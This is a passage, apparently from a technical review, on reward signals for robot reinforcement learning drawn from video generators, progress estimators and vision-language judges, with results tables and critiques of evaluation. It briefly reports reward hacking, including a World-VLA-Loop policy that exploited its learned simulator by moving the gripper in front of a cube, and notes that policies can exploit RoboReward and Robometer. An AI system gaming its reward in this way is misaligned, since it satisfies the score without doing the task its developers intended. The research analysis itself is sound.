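Optical flow covers the whole picture, including the arm. In a task like opening a drawer, the drawer's motion is what matters, and several systems extract only that from the generated video. This removes the background from the comparison, and also the body of whoever opens the drawer, because the drawer's motion looks the same regardless of who pulls it.

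Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GenFlowRL*, skip the pictures altogether. They retrained an image generator with a motion module to produce the paths of 128 points on the object, using 12,000 recordings of three different robot bodies. The program condenses each set of points into two quantities, how far their centre has moved since the first frame and how much the points have turned around it. Averaging in this way cancels some of the errors in single points. If T_goal and T_agent are these quantities for the generated and the actual motion, the matching reward is

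m = 1 − min(1, (T_agent − T_goal)² / C)

where C sets how much deviation it tolerates.

The matching reward is only part of what the agent receives. Until the robot completes a first subgoal, it earns up to 0.25 for bringing the gripper near the object. After the subgoal it earns 0.25 + 0.75m, and on completing the task it earns 1. The simulator provides the gripper's distance to the object and the tests for the subgoal and completion, so the generated motion replaces only the part of a hand-written reward between the subgoal and completion.

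Learning by trial and error made this system more tolerant of faulty generated motion than an imitation method was. The imitation method folded cloth in 90% of attempts when given the cloth's true motion as an expert folded it, but in only 35% when given generated motion. Yu and colleagues' agents succeeded in 95% and 80% of attempts, respectively. Their agents also learned faster on five Meta-World tasks than agents trained with VIPER's reward or Diffusion Reward. However, the points are two-dimensional positions in the image, so Yu and colleagues expect trouble with movements such as unscrewing a lid, where the object rotates out of the image plane.

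*Dream2Flow* (Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recovers the third dimension. It photographs the scene without the robot, because general video generators draw robots handling objects badly, and lets the generator show a person doing the task. Other networks then estimate depth and follow points on the object through the video. The reward has one term for moving the hand towards the object and one for progress:

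progress = t* / t_end

where t* is the moment in the goal video at which the object's points were closest to where they are now, and t_end is the moment at which the object stops moving. If the door has reached the position it had three quarters of the way through the generated motion, progress is 0.75, however long the robot took to get there.

The researchers trained three simulated robots to open a door with this reward and, separately, with the benchmark's hand-written one. Out of 100 door positions each:

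| Robot | Generated object motion | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | 100 | 99 |
| Four-legged robot with an arm | 100 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 94 | 96 |

The four-legged robot moved its base for better reach, while the humanoid pulled the door with the space between its fingers and palm. This is among the clearest results for goal videos because the generated reward matched a hand-written reward for the same task, which is a demanding comparison. However, the result covers only one task in simulation. On a real robot, Dharmarajan and colleagues used the object's motion to plan movements, not to train a policy.

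An object's motion doesn't determine how to hold it, which matters for a hand with many joints. In *Grounding Generated Video Plans in Simulation Towards Versatile Dexterous Controllers*, Wu, An and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked the hand as well. They photographed real objects, used the generator Seedance 2.0 to produce 2,500 clips of a hand moving them, and reconstructed the hand and object in three dimensions. They then rewarded a simulated robot hand for following both motions. They also had to add reward for touching the object with several fingers and for lifting it. When the object should have been in the air but was still on the table, they withheld most of the reward for copying the hand, so that the robot would gain little by imitating the lift without the object.

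Policies trained on groups of these motions succeeded in 78.6% of simulated attempts, averaged over 42 objects. A single policy that learned from all of them succeeded in 54.2% of attempts with five new objects. It also succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts on a real robot following newly generated videos.

*FloMo* (2026) compared policies with the same architecture that predicted either three-dimensional motion or video alongside their actions. Over three real tasks with 15 attempts each, the motion version succeeded in 91% of attempts and the video version in 40%. Neither policy used its prediction as a reward, but the gap supports the idea that much of what a video model predicts does not help with handling objects.

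### When the generator draws the wrong motion

Every method in this section assumes that the generated video shows the task done correctly. If the video shows a hand opening the upper drawer when the instruction was to open the lower one, a policy that follows the video perfectly opens the wrong drawer. More training makes this worse because it brings the robot's behavior closer to the video.

Scattered faults do less damage. Chen and colleagues replaced some of TeViR's goal frames with irrelevant or misplaced ones, and ran the same test on UniPi, a system that reads the robot's actions directly off a generated video:

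| Wrong frames | Pressing a handle: UniPi | Pressing a handle: TeViR | Closing a window: UniPi | Closing a window: TeViR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 1 in 8 | 40.0% | 86.7% | 10.0% | 56.7% |
| 2 in 8 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

An agent that learns by trial and error can get past one bad frame because the good frames around it still guide it toward the goal. But TeViR also mostly failed when two of the eight frames were bad.

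The simulator's physics can also correct a video's errors when the robot can't reproduce them. A simulated robot can't slide over the floor or pass one leg through the other, so it learns the closest movement its body allows. Albaba and colleagues give this as a reason why the generator Pika, whose videos often break physical laws, still led to a score of 385.9. In Wang and colleagues' test, goal videos in which the object jumped from place to place gave a return of 574 on pick-and-place, compared with 796 for ordinary goal videos and 454 for the dense reward alone. No robot could follow the jumping videos, yet they still improved on the dense reward, which again suggests that part of GenReward's benefit has little to do with what the video shows.

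The serious errors occur when a generated video looks smooth and physically possible but shows the wrong motion. When Albaba and colleagues used an older version of Kling, the humanoid learned an unbalanced gait with asymmetric leg movements. It scored about the same as with the newer version, so the score did not reflect the worse gait. In Dharmarajan and colleagues' 60 attempts on a real robot, 12 failed because of the generated video and eight because of tracking or robot errors. Six of those 12 videos distorted an object or invented a new one. For opening a toaster oven, two of the three video generators sometimes turned the door around the wrong axis. The robot succeeded in eight out of ten attempts with Veo 3, four with Kling 2.1 and two with Wan2.1.

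Better generators reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues gave several of them 50 pictures of robots and 50 of human hands, each with an instruction, and had a GPT-based judge decide whether the resulting video followed it:

| Generator | Robot videos | Human-hand videos |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 4% | 32% |
| Cosmos 3 (64 billion) | 78% | 70% |
| Guo and colleagues' model (14 billion) | 90% | 80% |

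The last model is Wan2.1 with further training on manipulation videos, so the weakness lay mainly in the generator's training, not its size. Guo and colleagues point out that developers optimise general video models for creative work and attractive pictures more than for exact physical motion. Their captions specify which hand moves, which of several similar objects it takes and how, which makes the instructions less ambiguous. When they trained the model on clips of fixed length instead of complete actions, its score on robot videos fell from 90% to 42%, probably because the instruction described an action that the clip didn't show in full.

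Even at 90%, one goal video in ten shows something other than the instructed task. A robot that acts on such a video wastes one attempt, but an agent that trains on it may learn the mistake over millions of steps. A person can easily check the video first when one video serves for a whole training run, as in Albaba and colleagues' experiments. That is impractical for TeViR, which generates a new goal video for every episode, or for thousands of clips. Wu and colleagues screened their 2,500 clips for reconstruction quality, and 83% passed. Of the roughly 2,000 that remained, just over 1,500 led to successful control in simulation. Some of the others showed movements that look natural but don't suit a robot hand, such as lifting a large object by the friction of the palm.

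## Video generators that estimate progress

A value model estimates how far an attempt has progressed, whereas likelihood rewards and goal-video rewards measure how much it resembles other video. A value model might score a shut drawer 0, a half-open one 0.5 and an open one 1, even if the arm moved in a way no expert would. The reward is either the value itself or the change in value from one step to the next. Researchers first trained such models on ordinary video, then used vision-language models, and in 2026 began to build them from video generators.

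### Counting the steps to a goal image

The order of frames in an unlabelled video gives a clue about progress. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIP, a method that uses this clue. VIP trains a network on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, and treats each clip as a successful attempt to reach its own last frame. Every frame before the last has a reward of −1, so a frame's value is the negative of the discounted number of frames remaining. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a frame 10 steps from the end has a value of −9.6, and one 100 steps away has a value of −63.4.

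VIP's network φ turns each image into a list of features, and training arranges the features so that distance stands for time remaining:

V(o, g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

Here o is the current image and g is a picture of the finished task, such as a photograph of the open drawer. The reward for moving from image o to image o′ is the change in value, which splits into two parts:

r = V(o′, g) − V(o, g) = (1 − γ)V(o′, g) + [γV(o′, g) − V(o, g)]

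The part in square brackets is a potential-based reward, which leaves the best policies unchanged. The other part is a small penalty at every step for being far from the goal. This penalty gives the agent a reason to open the drawer even without any other reward.

In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, an agent trained on VIP's reward succeeded in 40% of attempts. An agent with the same image features but only a sparse success reward never succeeded. On a real robot arm, the researchers recorded about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained policies to copy them, giving more weight to actions with higher rewards. These policies succeeded in 85% of 40 attempts, compared with 32.5% for policies that weighted every action equally. The network had seen no robot video in training, so some of what it learned about progress from human hands carried over to a gripper.

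*ViVa* (Dashora, Ghosh and Levine, 2025) also learns values from Ego4D, but its network outputs the value directly, and the method adds this value to the sparse task reward. (A different system from 2026, described below, has the same short name.) Training pushes each frame's value toward the next frame's value minus a one-step penalty. Because recordings contain detours and failures, transitions that seem to approach the goal get nine times as much weight as the rest, which lets the model learn from failed attempts as well as good ones.

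Dashora and colleagues trained the network first on about 3,000 hours of Ego4D video, then on recordings from the simulator where the agent would work. On a pick-and-place task, the Ego4D training doubled performance when there were few simulator recordings, and helped less as their number grew. Without any simulator recordings, the value model gave poor guidance. They also tried the potential-based form of the reward but dropped it because the returns varied more.

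### Progress as a fraction

Counting frames has an obvious drawback, because a slow video of a drawer has more frames than a fast one. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR* (2025), therefore predict a fraction. From a video of an expert they take a starting frame i, a goal frame g and a frame j in between, and train a network to estimate

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|

If the start is frame 0 and the goal is frame 100, the target for frame 30 is 0.3. The network outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, its estimate of progress, and a width that expresses its uncertainty. The reward is

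r = μ − 0.4H

where H is the distribution's entropy. The agent thus earns less in situations where the network is unsure how far along it is.

A network trained only on experts can still give confident but wrong estimates for a beginner's clumsy movements. Ayalew and colleagues address this by continuing to train the network while the agent learns. For frames from the agent's own attempts, the training target is 0.9 times the current estimate, so training moves an estimate of 0.6 towards 0.54. For expert frames, the target remains the true fraction. The estimate stays fairly high for agent frames that look like the expert's, because training on expert frames counteracts the reduction, but it keeps falling for frames that look unfamiliar.

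This "push-back" reintroduces some of the instability of adversarial training. The researchers trained agents on six Meta-World tasks, with 100 expert videos per task and no task reward. Their method beat five alternatives on most tasks, and push-back helped most on the harder tasks, such as opening a door. But on the easy task of reaching for a point, the agent's return peaked after about 10% of training and then declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the network kept lowering its estimates for an agent that already behaved like the expert. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses the same fraction as its target but pushes estimates for the agent's frames towards zero progress with high uncertainty.

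Ayalew and colleagues also trained their network on about 1.3 million frames of people working in kitchens and used it to weight robot demonstrations, half of which were failures. In a typical failure, the gripper missed the drawer handle by a few centimetres. Across four tasks with 20 attempts each, policies trained with this weighting did better on average than policies trained with VIP's weighting.

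These methods assume that an expert progresses steadily, so the frame halfway through a video shows the task half done. If a cook stops to find a spoon, the methods still count that time as progress.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model has seen many more scenes than any of these networks and can read an instruction, so the user doesn't need to supply a picture of the goal. Researchers have turned such models into value or reward models in several ways:

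| Model | What it reads | What it outputs | Training for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Instruction, first frame and the other frames in random order | Percentage complete for each frame | None |
| TOPReward | Instruction and the video so far | Log-probability of the answer "True" | None |
| RoboReward | Instruction and the video of a whole attempt | Score from 1 to 5 | 45,072 scored examples |
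| Robometer | Robot video | Progress for each frame, and which of two attempts is better | A million attempts by 21 kinds of robot |

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the percentage of a task completed in each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to produce steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. Shuffling the frames removes this shortcut, because the model has to use the content of each frame to estimate its progress. The first frame is still marked as the start, since many videos would look equally plausible played backwards.

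Value-order correlation, introduced with GVL, can be used to test such estimates on many datasets without training any policies. It is the rank correlation between the estimated values and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the values rise throughout an expert video and −1 if they fall throughout.

*TOPReward* (2026) describes a way to avoid asking for a number at all. Its prompt presents the robot's video, states that it shows the robot completing the instruction, and asks whether this is true. The reward is

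r_t = log p("True" | video up to step t, instruction)

This reward is also a likelihood, but of a word instead of a frame, so computing it requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The prompt's format also matters. The Gemini version gave weaker results, perhaps because Gemini's interface requires the question to be in a chat format.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3-VL to score each attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out, or had only partly carried out, and by cutting other videos short. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average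 error of 0.67 points on a test set checked by people. This was the lowest error of the 22 models tested, though the general-purpose models among them have since been superseded.

They then trained a robot arm by reinforcement learning with three different sources of reward. After training, the success rates over 20 attempts per task were:

| Source of reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
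|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The person gave only 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the gap between the last two rows comes from RoboReward's mistakes, not from extra detail in the human reward.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, in *ROBOMETER*, use failed attempts in another way. A failure has no obvious percentage for each frame, but a model can still learn that it is worse than a success. They therefore train their model on comparisons between attempts as well as on progress. (Policies can learn to exploit both Robometer and RoboReward.)

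### A generator that outputs a joint state and a number

Lv, Li and colleagues (*ViVa*, 2026) argue that vision-language models are good at recognising what is in a picture but poor at judging how a movement will continue. Generating video requires learning how movements continue, so they retrained Wan2.2, a general video generator, as a value model.

Lv and colleagues kept the generator's denoising process but changed what comes out:

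1. The program encodes the current camera views and the robot's joint readings as clean frames.
2. It adds two more frames that contain only noise.
3. The network denoises one of them into the robot's joint state 50 steps later, and the other into a single value.

ViVa doesn't generate video. When the researchers also trained it to predict future images, its value estimates became less accurate, probably because images are so much harder to predict than a single number that predicting them dominated the training.

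The training target for the value depends on the time left and on how the attempt ended. At step t of an attempt that lasts T steps, it is

(T − t)/T if the attempt succeeded

(T − t)/T + 1 if it failed

Three quarters of the way through, the target is 0.25 in a success and 1.25 in a failure. Lower values are better, but the published curves rise with progress, so they must show the value flipped.

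The current images often don't reveal how the attempt will end. Suppose one in five attempts that look like this three quarters of the way through goes on to fail. The average target is then 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. ViVa produces its estimate in one denoising step, and the best estimate available in one step is such an average. So, roughly,

estimate = share of the time left + probability of failure

The second term lets the model detect mistakes. In a successful attempt, the target improves at the same rate even while the robot fumbles, as in PROGRESSOR, so the model can learn that a crooked corner is a bad sign only from failed attempts.

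ViVa relies on people to label each attempt as a success or a failure, and its value model spreads that one judgment over thousands of images. For folding a shirt, success means a neat fold inside a marked zone within 200 seconds. For packaging, the robot must put an item in a box and close it with all the tabs interlocked within 300 seconds. The third training task is to tear a sheet off a roll of toilet paper, throw it away, rewind the loose end and seal it with a sticker.

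### Mistakes, milestones and real boxes

Lv and colleagues mainly compare ViVa with a baseline value model that is built on a vision-language network and sorts the expected return into 201 bins. They trained both on the same mixture of recordings from the three tasks. In a box-packaging attempt, the robot misaligned a corner and left part of the item hanging over the edge. ViVa's value dropped sharply at both mistakes, while the baseline's kept rising. In the toilet paper task, ViVa's value rose when the robot aligned the loose end and again when it applied the sticker, while the baseline's barely changed. During a successful shirt fold, the baseline's value was mostly flat, with erratic drops.

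These are individual attempts, which the researchers may have chosen because they show the difference well. Correlation scores cover more data, and ViVa scored best overall, but a competing vision-language model scored higher on box packaging. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better reward, because correlation with time favors a value that always rises, whether or not the robot makes mistakes. Suppose a model estimates progress at five moments of an attempt as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 1.0, with the dip marking a slip that the robot then corrects. Its rank correlation is only 0.7, although the dip may be correct. A model whose estimates keep rising through the slip can score 1, even though it is less useful as a reward.

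Lv and colleagues also tested which parts of ViVa matter. A version that predicted only the value, without the future joint state, still followed the progress of a shirt fold better than the vision-language model did. They attribute this to what the generator had learned from video. The comparison changes the whole network as well as its earlier training, however, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from video pretraining. Without the joint state, the model also missed two problems in a box attempt, a misaligned lid and an unsteady lift. Predicting 75 steps ahead instead of 50 made it miss a failed insertion. ViVa takes 0.18 seconds per estimate, compared with 0.32 for the rival, so the generator isn't slower here. (They also report that its value follows progress on folding trousers, which were not in the training data.)

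To see whether better values lead to better policies, Lv and colleagues used both models in RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence. RECAP doesn't add the value to a reward. It uses the value to work out whether an action left the robot better off than expected, and trains the policy to favour such actions. The first results were for packaging boxes on a real robot:

| Policy | Success | Boxes finished per hour |
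|---|---|---|
| π0.5, imitation only | 42% | 8 |
| GigaBrain-0, imitation only | 53% | 10 |
| GigaBrain-0, RECAP with the vision-language value model | 58% | 11 |
| GigaBrain-0, RECAP with ViVa | 73% | 14 |

In later results, policies trained with ViVa averaged 80% success, compared with 63.3% for those trained with the vision-language value model.

The reliability of these gaps depends on the number of attempts, which neither the table of first results nor Lv and colleagues' project page gives. The averages of 80% and 63.3% could come from as few as 30 attempts per policy, with 24 and 19 successes. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in seven with 30 attempts each, but only about one time in a hundred with 100 attempts each. The first results have the same problem, since a gap between 58% and 73% reaches twice its standard error only at about 80 attempts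 per policy.

The model that ViVa outperformed is also compact and follows an earlier design by Physical Intelligence. The result suggests that a video generator is a good starting point for a value model of this size, but it doesn't show how ViVa would compare with the strongest vision-language models of late 2026.

### A reward inside a simulator

ViVa judges images from real cameras. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, put the judge inside a video model that also simulates the robot's world. The policy practises on the generated video, 24 frames at a time. They started from Cosmos-Predict 2, a generator that NVIDIA trained for robotics, and added a small network, the reward head, that reads the generator's internal features and estimates whether the task has succeeded. The two parts train together:

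loss = video loss + λ Σ (estimated reward − true reward)²

The true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so this model learns to recognise completion rather than estimate how much of the task is done.

Such a simulator tends to overestimate success. When the gripper just misses an object, the original Cosmos model often generates a video in which the gripper picks it up anyway, and a reward based on that video would count the failure as a success. Liu and colleagues therefore collected about 35,000 recordings of successes and near-misses across 23 simulated tasks, then roughly 50 of each for every new task. Without the near-misses, the generated outcome matched the real one in 60% and 66% of cases on two simulated tasks, compared with 92% and 90% for the full system.

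Removing the reward head also made the generated video less accurate. On the same two tasks, the match between generated and real outcomes fell to 68% and 70%. Learning to tell success from failure apparently makes the generator a better simulator, because it has to preserve the small differences that decide the outcome.

Liu and colleagues compared the reward head with Qwen3-VL, which judged the same generated frames:

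| Judge | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 84% | 58% | 84% |
| Reward head | 88% | 90% | 94% |

These figures are the share of cases in which each judge matched the true outcome, with about 50 cases per task. The reward head's advantage was smaller in policy training. On two simulated tasks, policies reached 97.9% and 91.9% success with the reward head, and 93.9% and 88.0% with a Qwen model as judge. The reward head had also learned from labelled successes and failures on these tasks, while Qwen had no training on them.

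On a real robot arm, the researchers alternated between training the policy in the simulator and using its real attempts to improve the simulator. Each figure comes from 30 real attempts:

| Stage | Placing a cup on a plate | Pushing a cube into a dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After the first round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After the second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The first round also produced reward hacking. In the cube task, the policy learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, because the simulator did not yet model that movement accurately. Liu and colleagues added recordings of the policy's attempts on the real robot to the training data, and the next version of the simulator led to more precise pushing. This correction required new robot attempts and new labels of their outcomes. The method also works only for fairly short tasks so far, because the generated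 video blurs badly after about 300 frames.

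## How far the rewards carry over to new tasks, robots and scenes

A learned reward saves little work if every new task needs new robot attempts and labels. Video models would save more if they could score tasks, robots and rooms absent from their training videos. Papers report two kinds of evidence that they can. In a ranking test, researchers give the model recordings from the new setting and check whether better attempts receive higher rewards. In a training test, they use the reward to train a policy in the new setting and measure how often the policy succeeds. Papers often call both results generalization, although a reward can pass the ranking test and fail the training test.

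### Ranking attempts and training a policy

Suppose a reward model trained on drawers is used to score the opening of a cupboard door. It gives an average of 8 to recordings in which the door opens and 2 to recordings in which the arm flails, so it ranks the two groups correctly. It would also give 9 to an episode in which the gripper rests on the doorknob throughout, but none of the recordings shows this. Reinforcement learning may well produce this behavior, because it searches for whatever raises the score.

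McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied a related failure in rewards learned from people's preferences. Researchers had mostly judged such a reward by the policy trained alongside it, but McKinney and colleagues found that the same reward can fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed could depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of attempts in its data. Training length matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained well on a corrected reward in a simulated pandemic, but that in a glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

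A learned reward can also be inaccurate in a new setting and still train a good policy. In one experiment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), adding a second goal block to a small grid world distorted the learned reward, but an agent trained on this reward still behaved well. Many different rewards favour the same behaviour, so an error does harm only if it changes which behaviour gets the most reward.

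A reward model's accuracy on recordings is a useful guide to how well it will train policies. Lee and colleagues measured the errors of RoboReward versions from different stages of training on held-out recordings of three simulated tasks, then trained policies with each version. The more accurate versions generally led to better policies. Liang and colleagues also checked that the trends from Robometer's scoring tests held when they trained policies in simulation.

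Ranking tests are common mainly because they don't require training a policy. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), a study of rewards for robot manipulation, compares so many versions of its reward model that training a policy with each would be impractical. It instead tests how well each version ranks 250 recorded attempts by two robot policies, neither of which supplied data for fine-tuning the models. People graded each attempt, and the study compares the rankings with these grades using Kendall's rank correlation, roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A model that misorders a quarter of the pairs scores 0.5.

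The main tests of video models differ in what changed and in how far the researchers went:

| What changed | System | Ranking test | Policies trained in the new setting | Other rewards in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of arm and task | VIPER | Expert against random video | 1 pairing | Exploration bonus |
| Task | Diffusion Reward | 15 tasks | 8 tasks | Exploration bonus and sparse task reward |
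| Task | AnimateDiff with a small second model | Good against poor video, to choose settings | 7 tasks | Sparse task reward |
| Colour | XIPER | 1 task | 8 tasks | Exploration bonus |
| Body shape | XIPER | Not reported | 3 tasks | Exploration bonus |
| Simulation to real arm | XIPER | Recorded episodes | None | None |
| Object | ViVa | 50 attempts | None | None |

### A familiar arm with a familiar task

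Escontrela and colleagues trained one video model on demonstrations by two simulated robot arms, a Sawyer that performed 23 tasks and a Panda that performed 30. The arms had 20 tasks in common, which makes 33 different tasks and 66 possible pairings of arm and task. The demonstrations lack 13 of these pairings, three for the Panda and ten for the Sawyer. The model also receives a task label, so the researchers could use it to predict video of a pairing that was not in the demonstrations.

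The researchers tried one pairing, the Panda with a saucepan. From a single starting frame, the model generated a reasonable video of the Panda doing the task. It also assigned a higher likelihood to expert video of this pairing than to video of random movement. The researchers then trained a policy on the likelihood reward, and it learned the task without any demonstration of a Panda handling the saucepan.

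This test trained an agent without help from any task reward. But the model had already learned the Panda's appearance from 30 other tasks and the saucepan task from the Sawyer, so it only had to combine them. One success is also weak evidence of how often such combinations work, since a method that worked for only half of all pairings would still pass a single test half the time. Testing the other 12 pairings would have taken fairly little extra work, because the video model and the simulator already existed.

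### Tasks missing from the videos

Huang and colleagues tested Diffusion Reward's entropy reward with the same simulated arm on 15 Meta-World tasks that were missing from its expert videos. They computed the reward for attempts of varying quality. Better attempts still tended to get higher rewards, but the differences were smaller than on familiar tasks.

Huang and colleagues then trained policies on five unfamiliar tasks, with four runs each, and later on three more. On the first five, Diffusion Reward clearly beat VIPER's reward, the exploration bonus and the sparse reward alone. On the other three, it mostly beat VIPER's reward, but they mention only one advantage over the exploration bonus, a quicker start on the task of reaching a point behind a wall.

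In all eight tasks the agent also received the sparse task reward, which makes the result easier to explain. The video model isn't given the task instruction, so it assigns the same reward to the same footage of a half-open drawer whether the task is to open the drawer or to shut it. Only the sparse reward distinguishes the two tasks. The video model could help on a new task just by rewarding behaviour that most tasks share, such as moving the gripper towards an object.

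Another experiment by Huang and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained AMP's discriminator on closing a door, froze it, and used it as a reward for opening a drawer. It worked fairly well, although less well than Diffusion Reward. They suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise reaching for objects. Rewarding behaviour that tasks share is useful, but it is a weaker form of generalization than recognising when a new task is going well.

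A text-to-video model can at least take the new task's name as input. Luo and colleagues included seven new Meta-World tasks in their follow-up to TADPoLe, and the table below gives results only for these. It also gives each model's Fréchet video distance (FVD) on new tasks, a standard measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones. A lower FVD is better.

| Video model behind the reward | FVD on new tasks | Policy success on new tasks |
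|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, further trained | 915 | 21% |
| Small model only | 3,081 | 25% |
| AnimateDiff, unchanged | 4,470 | 33% |
| Combination, small model leading | 1,238 | 38% |
| AnimateDiff, adapted with still images | 2,316 | 40% |
| Combination, AnimateDiff leading | 1,250 | at least 59% |

The model that generated the most realistic videos of the new tasks provided the worst reward. Luo and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to score frames the agent has produced, not generate good video from nothing. The results support this, though with three runs per task the order of the middle rows could easily change. Like the TADPoLe experiments they follow, these experiments added a sparse success reward on Meta-World, so they don't show that the video model's reward alone is enough to learn a new task.

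Before training, the researchers also ran a small ranking test. They scored one good and one poor video under different noise levels and window lengths, and kept settings that gave the good video the higher reward. This is a sensible use of a ranking test because it rules out bad settings before a training run that takes a lot of compute.

*Grana* (2026) provides a stronger test of new tasks. Its model, which estimates a robot's progress, scored recorded attempts at two tasks for which none of the compared reward models had received reward labels. Policies trained on the scored recordings succeeded in 65.0% of attempts at inserting a star and 66.7% at moving tubes from a box to a rack, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for the best competing rewards. Four of the reward models were also tested on scoring 50 unfamiliar tasks, and policies trained with the lower-error models did as well or better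 on both the star and tube tasks.

These policies learned from a fixed set of 50 recordings for the first task and 45 for the second. They could not try new movements during training, so they had less opportunity to find behaviour that the reward scores too highly. The result is good evidence for using such a model to sort existing robot data, but weaker evidence for using its rewards to train a robot by trial and error.

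### When the robot looks different

Small visual changes can disrupt a likelihood reward. In the expert videos of the Atari game *Pong*, the opponent's score is always zero. Escontrela and colleagues found that their agent behaved erratically as soon as the opponent scored a point, because the new number had never appeared in the video model's training data. Hiding the scoreboard made the policies more stable.

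A change of colour can do less harm if it lowers the reward equally in every frame. If an orange robot gets −40 for running and −60 for falling, and painting it grey lowers both rewards by 30, they become −70 and −90, so running is still 20 points better. A change of shape is more likely to affect some poses more than others. If a thicker body lowers the reward for running by 45 but the reward for falling by only 15, running gets −85 and falling −75, so the agent does better by falling.

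XIPER (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) extends VIPER. It tries to remove the visual difference between agent and expert by translating each of the agent's frames into the expert's style before computing the likelihood reward.

The translation network T has no matching pairs of frames to learn from. Yang and colleagues train it together with a second network, the critic f, using the objective

min over T, max over f: average of f(T(o)) − average of f(o′) + λ × average of c(o, T(o))

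Here o is a frame of the agent and o′ is a frame from the expert's domain. The critic is trained to give translated frames higher scores than real frames from the expert's domain, while the translator is trained to lower the scores of its own frames. The translator succeeds when the critic can no longer distinguish the two sets. The cost c measures how much the translation changes a frame, and λ sets the weight of this cost.

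Without the cost, a translator could match the two sets as a whole and still pair the wrong frames. Suppose half of the grey frames show a pole leaning left and half show it leaning right. A translator that swaps left and right produces the same collection of orange frames as one that preserves the angle, so the critic cannot distinguish the two translators. With the swap, the reward would favour the wrong correction. The cost is higher for the swap than for a simple change of colour.

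The two networks train on videos of random movement from both domains, and the video model trains separately on expert videos from the expert's domain. The researchers collected 50 episodes per task in each domain. Using random movement in both domains is probably important. If the translator learned to turn grey frames of random movement into orange frames of expert movement, it might make a clumsy agent look skilful, which would then earn a high reward for doing nothing useful.

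Once both parts have finished training, the researchers freeze them. The reward for a new frame is

r_t = ln p(T(o_t) | T(o_{t−16}), …, T(o_{t−1})) + exploration bonus

Although the critic and the translator compete, as in adversarial imitation, their contest ends before reinforcement learning begins.

### Eight colours, three bodies and a real arm

Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on eight simulated tasks in which the expert videos showed an orange body and the agent being trained had a grey one. The tasks included running as the cheetah, walking on four legs, catching a ball in a cup and balancing a pole on a cart. In three other tasks, the agent had a thicker body or pole than the expert, which changes how it moves as well as how it looks.

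The agents learned from images for 10 million steps without any task reward, with three runs per task. The researchers compared XIPER with three alternatives, all using the same learning algorithm:

- VIPER's reward without translation
- an adversarial method that receives expert videos translated into the agent's style
- an adversarial method that learns features shared by both domains

XIPER scored highest on most tasks (9 out of 12 according to the paper, although the two sets contain 11). VIPER's reward worked reasonably well after the change of colour but collapsed after the change of shape. This would follow if a new colour lowers most rewards by a similar amount and a new shape does not. Both adversarial methods did poorly in both sets, and the researchers stopped the second method after 5 million steps because it had settled early on a poor policy.

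XIPER depends heavily on the quality of its translations. Yang and colleagues trained several translators and measured the distance between their output and real frames from the expert's domain. Poor translators led to poor policies on all three tasks in this test. Middling translators were good enough for the movement tasks, where they sometimes matched or beat the best one, but the policies trained with them failed completely at balancing the pole. A slight error in the translated angle can make a falling pole look upright, but it matters little for a running leg.

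On running, the reward also correlated closely with the task reward across 100 episodes from random and expert policies. This is an easy test, because any reward that separates the two groups produces a high correlation, even if it orders episodes within each group at random. The test also leaves out the intermediate behavior that a policy shows for most of its training.

The final experiment used a real robot arm that had to reach a target. The expert videos came only from simulation, and the translator learned from random movement in simulation and on the real arm. It removed cables and other hardware from the real images and made them look like simulation frames. On recorded episodes of random movement by the real arm, XIPER's rewards rose and fell much as the task reward did.

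Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no robot learned anything in this experiment. Reaching is also an unusually favourable task for XIPER, since an arm that moves at random passes through most of the positions it will need. Random movement almost never opens a closed drawer, so the translator would have few pictures of an open drawer to learn from. The researchers list this dependence on random movement as a limitation for precise tasks with many steps.

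TADPoLe has no translator, but changes to the simulator helped it somewhat. Luo and colleagues added green grass and a blue sky to their simulated humanoid and dog environments, and started every episode in the same pose. The scenery probably made the frames look more like the photographs in the generator's training data. The researchers left Meta-World's artificial look unchanged.

### Trousers instead of shirts

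Lv and colleagues trained ViVa, their value model, on shirts but not trousers, and then tested it on 50 attempts at folding trousers. People marked the frames in which the robot reached a milestone, and the researchers compared the model's average value shortly before and after each one:

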